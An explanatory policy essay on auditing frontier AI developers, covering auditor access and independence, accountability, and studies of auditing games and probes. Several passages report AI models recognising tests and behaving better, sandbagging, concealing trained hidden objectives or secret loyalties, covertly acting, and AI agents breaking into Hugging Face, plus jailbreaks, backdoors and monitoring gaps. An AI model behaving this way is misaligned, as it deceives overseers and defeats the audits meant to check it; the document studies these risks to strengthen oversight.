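# Guaranteeing auditors access to AI models and requiring developers to respond to audit findings

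## What an AI audit is and when it holds a developer to account

In an audit, a qualified auditor systematically compares what an organisation does with what it has claimed, or with a standard it ought to meet, and reports a conclusion. Accountants audit the financial statements of listed companies in this way, and laboratories test children's toys against safety rules. An AI audit examines a developer, a company that trains AI models, and the auditor normally comes from outside that company. The audit may cover a single model, how the developer protects its models from theft, how it decides that a model is safe to release, or how closely it monitors the models its own staff use. A finding is the auditor's conclusion that a claim is unsupported, that the developer falls short of a standard, or that a risk is present.

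Governments and researchers are interested in auditing because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does and have commercial reasons to describe them favourably. An audit can narrow this gap in knowledge, but it does not by itself oblige the developer to act on the findings.

### How the idea entered AI policy

Early policy proposals for auditing algorithms mostly left the work to the companies that built or used them. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) criticised this in *Outsider Oversight*, pointing out that journalists, academics and campaigners had uncovered some of the most striking failures, sometimes where official testers had missed them. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The agency overlooked that the software could misidentify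 Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men until an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League drew attention to the problem. The paper also compared thirteen audit schemes, from organic food labelling to clinical trials, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable and that much would depend on who audits, with what access and with what follow-up.

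A year later Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, extended the argument to large language models. They used the term "external scrutiny" to cover audits, access for outside researchers and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They gave outsiders two jobs. The first is to check what developers claim, since a company may hide what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. The second is to discover problems that the developer has missed. This second job fits the ordinary idea of an audit less well, because an auditor cannot compare a model with a standard for a danger that nobody has yet described. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested that the outsiders might be better understood as scientists than as auditors.

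*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition so far of a frontier AI audit. Under this definition, an outside party rigorously checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and assesses how the developer builds and runs its systems against the standards that apply. Both parts depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

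Brundage and colleagues favour requiring developers to publish more but think that publication alone is not enough. Some important details are confidential for good reason (a precise account of how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon would itself be dangerous), and many others mean little without an expert to interpret them. Developers may also run their riskiest systems only inside the company, where tests of the public product reveal nothing about them. And readers have grounds to doubt a company that assesses itself. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from the developer Anthropic, gives two similar reasons for showing certain information to outside evaluators but not to the public: its usefulness to malicious actors and its commercial sensitivity. Developers have an obvious interest in the commercial reason, but the danger of helping attackers is harder to dismiss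 and is reason enough for somebody other than the general public to do part of the checking.

Brundage and colleagues judge that nobody had carried out frontier AI auditing in this full sense by the end of 2025. The nearest examples, such as a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached only the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in the demand for auditing, but they are also well placed to know how little of it there was.

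### Audits, evaluations and inspections

People use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, but readers can draw different conclusions from each. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as establishing whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An audit may draw on both, but it ends in a conclusion about whether the developer's statements are accurate or whether the developer meets a standard. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, for example, that score is an evaluation result. It becomes audit evidence when the auditor uses it to decide whether the developer was right to place the model below the danger threshold in its own safety policy.

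Developers run many evaluations themselves, usually with better access than any outsider has, but the company that picks the tests and interprets the scores also profits from the release. An outside evaluation of a single model removes some of this conflict of interest, but it is still much narrower than an audit of the developer. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo has something to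 gain from this argument, because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator (an outside examiner who works inside the developer's premises or systems for an extended period). But Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine whole companies, also hold that tests of isolated models miss risks arising from how a company operates.

Embedded evaluation is best understood as a way of working, which may or may not amount to an audit. Embedded evaluators are carrying out an audit if they check claims or compare practices with a standard and report the result, but not if they only help the developer design better tests. Anthropic began to give a METR team access close to that of its employees in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's agreements fell short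 of what its chief executive had promised.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that banking regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access but weaker on power, because a bank inspector acts for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can publish its assessment but cannot compel Anthropic to change anything.

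That difference in power sets a government inspection apart from a private audit. The questions and methods may be the same, so Raji and colleagues count public inspections of nursing homes among third-party audits. For AI, Brundage and colleagues prefer that private auditors do most of the examining, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and because they would rather not concentrate all oversight in one institution. But they want public authorities to set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading work.

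### Who carries out the audit, and who controls the auditor

Auditors in other fields classify audits by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, and many corporate AI ethics teams do something like this. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines the products or hires someone to do so, usually to check that the company has kept to the contract. A city buying face recognition software might check it for bias in this way. In a third-party audit, one of these parties or a regulator engages someone ostensibly independent specifically to do the audit.

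Raji and colleagues use the word "ostensibly" deliberately. They argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few obligations afterwards. Their example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned an audit from a consultancy and controlled its scope. The consultancy reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the data or the models. HireVue then handled the publicity, and people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results.

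Independence, then, is the auditor's freedom to reach and report a conclusion without fearing punishment or hoping for reward from the developer. It depends a good deal on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can dismiss the auditor or decline to renew the contract. There is decent evidence on each of these from outside AI, much of which Raji and colleagues collect:

- On choice, car owners who may select their own emissions inspector tend to favour lenient ones, and stations that fail too many cars lose customers.
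- On payment, a two-year randomised trial found that environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firms did.
- On dismissal, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen both audited and advised the energy company Enron, and feared losing a very lucrative client. Many people see that fear as one cause of accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

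Being paid by the audited company does not in itself disqualify an auditor. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor in six of the ten third-party schemes surveyed by Raji and colleagues, including the audits of listed companies' accounts. In all six, the auditor needs accreditation, which an outside body can withhold. There is no established equivalent for AI auditors yet.

Anderljung and colleagues note that a developer that gives up the choice of auditor can still control the audit by declaring certain questions out of scope or deciding who hears about the results. They also note that whoever grants access can in effect veto the audit. Paying the same fee whatever the auditor finds does not fully remove the developer's influence either. As Brundage and colleagues observe, an auditor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable report.

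Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows that an evaluator can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and rules out equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that it may depend very little on Anthropic's fees, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the evaluation directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard that would rule out Accenture however small the fee.

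One analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. But auditors who stay also learn more, so replacing them frequently loses knowledge, and the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. Both the leniency and the learning will be strong for embedded evaluators.

### What accountability requires

Even a perfectly independent audit may change nothing. Explaining what is missing in that case requires a definition of accountability, and the most useful one comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* in 2007 to establish when European public bodies could properly be called accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor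 has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Transparency does not meet this definition, because a company can put thousands of pages on its website that no one in particular has the task of reading. Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, so a developer that publishes its audits and answers questions about them is already accountable. Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only supplying information, without any commitment. His version seems better for judging audits, because it distinguishes developers that can disregard a finding without penalty from those that cannot.

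Bovens's definition of accountability is also less strict than it sounds. The consequence need only be possible, and people often change their conduct beforehand to avoid it. It can be informal, such as bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose it. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot order an end to it, so they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. Even the obligation to give an account can be self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits.

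In an AI audit, the developer is the actor. The forum may be a government overseer (a public body that receives audit reports or examines developers itself) or, more loosely, the customers, investors and reporters who read a published report. Few of them could interpret a developer's internal records, so the auditor gathers and interprets the information for them. The stage at which the actor informs the forum therefore has three steps. The auditor needs *access* to the relevant models, records and staff, and must use it to reach a *finding*. The third step is *disclosure* of the finding to a forum outside the developer. The forum then questions the developer, whose *response* is either to correct the fault or to give reasons for leaving it. The forum judges that response, and a bad one can bring a *consequence*, such as a fine or a lost contract.

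A hypothetical case shows why all five are necessary. A developer's safety policy states that monitoring software checks everything its AI agents do on the company's computers, but the software does not cover one research cluster, where a third of the agents run. If the auditor can only send questions to the model and read its answers, the auditor does not find the gap and writes a favourable report. If the auditor also has the logs, but the contract limits the audit to the model's behaviour, the auditor may notice the gap but is not free to record it as a finding. If the auditor does record it, but the developer can block publication and does not have to report to any overseer, the finding reaches only the people who wrote the inaccurate policy.

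The later steps can fail just as completely. The finding might reach an overseer, and the developer might reply that it takes monitoring very seriously, without saying whether it will extend the software to the cluster. Or the developer might answer properly and promise to finish the work by March, then miss the deadline, with nobody able or willing to penalize it for the delay. In that case, the agents on the cluster still run unmonitored even though the auditor did everything right.

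An audit that lacks some of the five steps can still be useful, because developers often fix problems without being required to. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems in models before release under voluntary arrangements, and Brundage and colleagues report that the developers then addressed them. The missing steps matter when the developer would rather not act, for instance because extending the monitoring would delay a release by two months.

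## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor has enough access if they would probably find out if the developer's claim were false. How much access that takes depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help people make nerve agents, an auditor who can only type questions and read the answers could refute the claim with one harmful answer. They could not confirm it, because there are far too many possible wordings to try. If the developer claims that the model lacks the knowledge, the auditor needs to train the model a little further and test whether it then shows that knowledge. If the developer says it removed the relevant chemistry papers from the training data, the auditor needs to search the data. To catch the monitoring gap in the earlier example, the auditor needs to read logs and talk to staff, and access to the model would not help.

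Many calls for audits don't specify what kind of access auditors should have. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) criticised this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which describes the different kinds of access and what each allows an auditor to do.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an informative audit requires at least this much access. Black-box tests produce concrete evidence about the actual system, and the results should match how it behaves in practice. They also let the auditor test situations that have not yet come up in real use, and they work whatever the model's internal design.

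Casper and colleagues agree that querying a model is useful, but they list several weaknesses of black-box tests. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they often overlook jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour). Auditors also cannot study the model separately from any filters that the developer has placed around it. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because its explanations tend not to match its reasoning. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Google took a different view when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, saying that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing the system's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call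 this claim unsubstantiated.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model gave to each word of its answer, or the reasoning that it wrote before answering. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 5,000 attempts, an auditor who makes 500 attempts will probably never see it, but an auditor with the probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without seeing it. Written reasoning can help show whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because it declined to use it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

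Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count written reasoning as part of black-box access. They place basic fine-tuning (training the model further on the auditor's own examples) under grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues place it under white-box access. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore give an auditor a lot of access or very little, so it is safer for the contract to list what the auditor may do.

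White-box access lets the auditor examine and work with the model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how a small change to the input or weights would alter the result). Auditors can use gradients to search methodically for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, developing them on open models, whose internals anyone can study, and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training has only suppressed, sometimes with a few examples.

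Activations can also support a claim that something is absent, which is very hard to do from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with only black-box access can hold many conversations and report that the model did not pander in any of them. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. Finding no distinction is stronger evidence than the conversations alone, but it is not proof, since the auditor's method of reading activations may have missed one.

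Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, including its training data, code, internal test results, logs and staff knowledge. It helps the auditor trace a problem to its source and judge whether the developer responded sensibly to earlier warnings. Audits of widely used training datasets, for example, have uncovered hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Knowing what the developer has tested also lets the auditor concentrate on untested areas. The developer compiles much of this information itself, so the auditor needs some way to check it against the model or the logs.

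Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access and methods the auditor had, because a finding of no problems means little without that information. But their paper surveys techniques, and many of its examples come from image models or from language models much weaker than today's. It shows what auditors can do with deeper access, but not how often that access would change an audit's conclusion.

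### Models that can tell they are being tested

The case for black-box testing relies on models behaving the same in tests as in use, and this has become harder to assume since 2024. Several recent models have written in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and models sometimes behave better when they think so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes this its main argument for giving outside evaluators more access. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate at which the model acted covertly from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment required changing the model's reasoning partway through, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

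Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either, because the model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model put into words. The tools behind these figures are still new, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap suggests that an auditor who sees only text would miss most cases.

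Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's unedited written reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can also suppress a model's recognition of tests by adjusting its activations, and Apollo thinks outside evaluators should then be able to do the same. It also thinks outsiders should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or can do equally good work another way. This parity rule avoids having to predict which techniques will matter next year. But it would give outsiders little access if the developer's own evaluators looked at very little, so it only works alongside a fixed minimum.

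Apollo evaluates models for deception and would use this access itself. It wrote the piece with AVERI, the organisation of Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two documents are not fully independent. The argument is persuasive for claims about deception and loss of control, but it does not justify demanding activations when the claim is about, say, how quickly the developer fixes security flaws.

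### Time, computing power, staff and the choice of questions

Even an auditor with excellent access may not have enough time to use it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model and release something different from what the evaluators examined.

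Brundage and colleagues warn that after a model is released, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer updates the model and the software around it. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors therefore need some continuing access, for instance through automated monitoring, as well as a period of intensive work.

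Computing power and the number of permitted queries determine how much testing an auditor can do. Limits on how often people can query a public model may keep an auditor from getting statistically significant results. Auditors also benefit from the help of the developer's engineers. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model properly depends on settings that may have taken the developer weeks or months to work out, so an auditor who receives working code can start much sooner.

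Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff and see governance records and information about how the company allocates its computing power. Documents may set out a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but interviews can reveal whether people follow it when a deadline is close, or whether anyone objected to the last release.

Access is much less useful if the developer decides what the auditor may ask. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. But the investigation covered only seven questions agreed beforehand, and the researchers could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.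 But How Much?*). Under terms like these, an auditor who finds a problem outside the agreed questions has no clear right to pursue it.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, it may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". The Code does list what evaluation teams should receive: the model's specification, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data, test sets and past results. Apollo Research notes that "adequate access" for a developer's own evaluators includes written reasoning, activations and gradients. But both lists apply only "as appropriate", so a developer can easily argue that a particular evaluation does not need them.

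Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with three Access Levels, which they match to the Code's three phrases. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Phrase in the Code | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, versions without safety training, and the option to switch filters off | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
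| AL2 | State of the art | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | Settings for tools and for running the model, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | More innovative | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

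They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision to release depends on the results. They think developers clearly could provide AL2 now. To their knowledge, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

The levels give developers and evaluators a useful common vocabulary. But the match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. AL1 is also an odd description of current best practice, because it includes 20 business days and evaluators of prominent models have had about five. More importantly, the suggested uses depend on how risky the model is, but the access an auditor needs also depends on the claim being tested. Even for a minor update, testing a claim that the model no longer contains some dangerous knowledge would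 require fine-tuning, which AL1 does not include. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, which would solve this problem if developers did so according to the claims being tested.

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Auditors take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they can rule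 out that the developer has deceived them about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues do not think either level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Extensive access to a model does not guarantee high assurance, because an auditor may have the model's activations and gradients and still never look at how the company operates.

### Experiments on access, data and computing power

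Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access generally do not replace each other, although deeper access may partly compensate for a short evaluation. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether an auditor who cannot see inside a model can compensate with more queries or computing power. Cen is also one of the two researchers who argued for black-box access as the minimum.

In place of a human auditor, they used a small neural network called a probe. The probe receives whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict, such as whether an answer is a lie. The researchers then varied three resources together:

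- access, from the model's output alone, through its numerical scores, to the activations in its hidden layers (the successive stages of calculation between input and output);
- data, meaning how many queries or responses the auditor has;
- compute, meaning the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

For every combination, they trained probes 64 times and plotted the best result. They could then draw curves through combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a combination with deep access and few queries lies on the same curve as one with shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. The scores are a lower bound on what is achievable, because a better-designed probe might do better with the same resources.

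The first task was to measure unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort cases into two classes, on artificial data about two groups of people. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' average predictions, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the classifier's prediction for a person, A is the person's group and E is the average. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the other resources. With probes of at least moderate size, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference in average outputs, and an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it.

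The second task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data and compute it had. On average, access to the model's numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Together these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, so even full access did not make detection reliable across the range of data and compute budgets.

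The access an auditor needs also depends on how well the developer hides the substitution, which the auditor cannot know in advance. In the main experiment, the substitute response had about the same level of confidence as the true one. When the researchers dropped this matching for comparison, the numerical score alone allowed near-perfect detection. A determined developer could also try to falsify the activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be much harder than changing an answer.

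The third task used four open-weight language models (ones anyone can download) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A model received a simple statement, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and had to say whether it was true. Hidden instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the answer but not the instructions. With 3,000 example conversations and without access to any hidden layers, it scored an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 using 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the first layer, the one closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

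Individual models differed from the averages. Using the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing hidden layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on one model might therefore get it wrong for another.

The same probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately picked a wrong option, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong options, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made the results slightly worse, and more access did too for some kinds of lie, probably because the probes had adapted too closely to the lies they had trained on. Auditors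 of a new model do not know how it might lie, so 0.67 is a more realistic figure for them than 0.99.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five input features and three small hidden layers. They are far smaller than any language model, so a frontier audit should not be expected to produce the same numbers. The reasoning behind the results should still apply, because a model's outputs contain the information needed to measure a gap in outputs, while a bare yes or no contains very little information about which input produced it. The lie detection task is more informative because it used real language models, but the lies were mostly short answers to single questions, given on instruction. A frontier model that conceals something over hours of work as an agent may behave differently. The researchers also had correct labels for every lie, which real auditors lack. They did not vary access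 to weights, training data, internal documents or logs, so the experiments cannot show how valuable outside-the-box access is.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit, and that developers and auditors could negotiate trade-offs among the three. A developer that refuses to open its model's internals might offer more queries instead. Those queries could make up for the missing access in a fairness audit, but only partly in lie detection. In the manipulation task, no amount of data made up for seeing only the predictions, and a dishonest developer would be most eager to offer the exchange in that case.

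### Auditing games

An auditing game is closer to a real audit, because the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had auditors with different levels of access look for a hidden objective in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not.

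This is the most direct evidence that deeper access can change an audit's conclusion, but it comes from a single game with one hidden objective. The successful auditors had both white-box access (the weights) and outside-the-box access (the training data), so we can't tell from this outcome alone which of the two they needed. The game also did not test whether deeper access leads auditors to accuse harmless models. Nobody appears to have repeated it in its original form, although two later studies developed the idea and got less encouraging results.

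In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, included harmless models among those to be audited. A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities, for instance by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and tried to make them hard to tell apart. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, which is still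 worse than chance.

Training was nonetheless the most useful form of access in the game. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Fine-tuning access therefore helps an auditor measure what a model can do more than it helps prove that the model was hiding it. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured how often any method succeeds. The test was also hard, because one team was trying to fool the other, as a malicious developer might.

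In *AuditBench*, a larger study, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

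With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Black-box tools that used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts did best, with the most successful reaching 58 per cent. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but added little or nothing on most of the others. One white-box tool, which adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. On models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it, the best black-box tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts, even after the models had been trained most thoroughly not to confess. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the best black-box tools helped much less, and their advantage largely disappeared after the same training.

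This need not contradict the 2025 game, because the two studies compared different things. Unlike the successful auditors in 2025, the agent in *AuditBench* never had the training data. The most effective black-box tools also used options that an auditor limited to a public chat interface would not have, such as writing the start of the model's answer or making it continue plain text outside a conversation. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, and developers have an interest in finding that black-box tools are good enough, but the team has released its models and code so that others can check the results.

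Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent used the tool too little, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Experienced human auditors may do better than a small AI model, but an auditor who has never worked with a model's activations probably won't learn much more with access to them than through a chat window alone.

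## Trade secrets and security as reasons to limit access

Developers can justify refusing much of this access by arguing that deep access exposes trade secrets, personal data or the model's weights, that a leak could do more harm than the audit does good, and that auditors can't have the access without the exposure. If all three claims are true, developers are right to offer auditors little more than a chat window. Each claim has some truth, but the third is the weakest, and the argument fails without it.

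### What deep access exposes

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce to map the security risks of letting outsiders examine frontier models. Its report, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Google funded the work, which covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. The report sorts the risks into seven categories:

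- model theft, in which someone gets a working copy of the model by copying its weights or by training an imitation on its answers (distillation);
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, such as inserting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, in which someone steals an evaluator's passwords or keys;
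- access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends and someone exploits it.

An Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access clearly helps, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. These are the ratings for the risks closest to the developers' argument, with a dash where the report gives none:

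| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | Medium |
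| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings support the developers' claim, but they also show that different kinds of access endanger different secrets. Only reading the model's internals is rated a high risk for theft, so fear of losing its weights gives a developer no reason to withhold test results. Ordinary queries are rated a medium risk for theft because of distillation, and developers sell that kind of access to the public. OpenAI has said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the paid service open to any customer.

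The report does not treat personal data as a separate category, although such data could leak along with training data. Researchers have extracted some of the training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so withholding the dataset does not fully protect the people in it. Logs may contain users' conversations, but an auditor checking whether monitoring software covers every AI agent needs to know which runs it covered and rarely needs to read the conversations. The developer can often remove personal details before sharing the logs.

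Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the real cases they cite did not involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a serious precedent for the risk of handing out copies of a model, but a much weaker one for the risk of letting an auditor work with a model that stays on the developer's computers.

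### Whether a leak would do more harm than the audit does good

The matrix can't settle this question because it rates how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

The damage from a leak depends heavily on what leaks. Someone who steals the weights of a model that is very good at hacking can train away its refusals and run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. This would harm the public as well as the developer. A leaked release date or training method mostly costs the developer money. But the developer bears that whole cost while the benefits of the audit go largely to other people, so it will tend to refuse access that would be worthwhile overall. Security is a strong reason to limit access to the weights of dangerous models, but developers should not be the only ones who decide whether protecting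 commercial secrets justifies limiting access.

There is less evidence on the size of the benefit, but some comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* lists comprehensive model access among the things that made American and British government testers' attempts to break the company's safeguards more effective.

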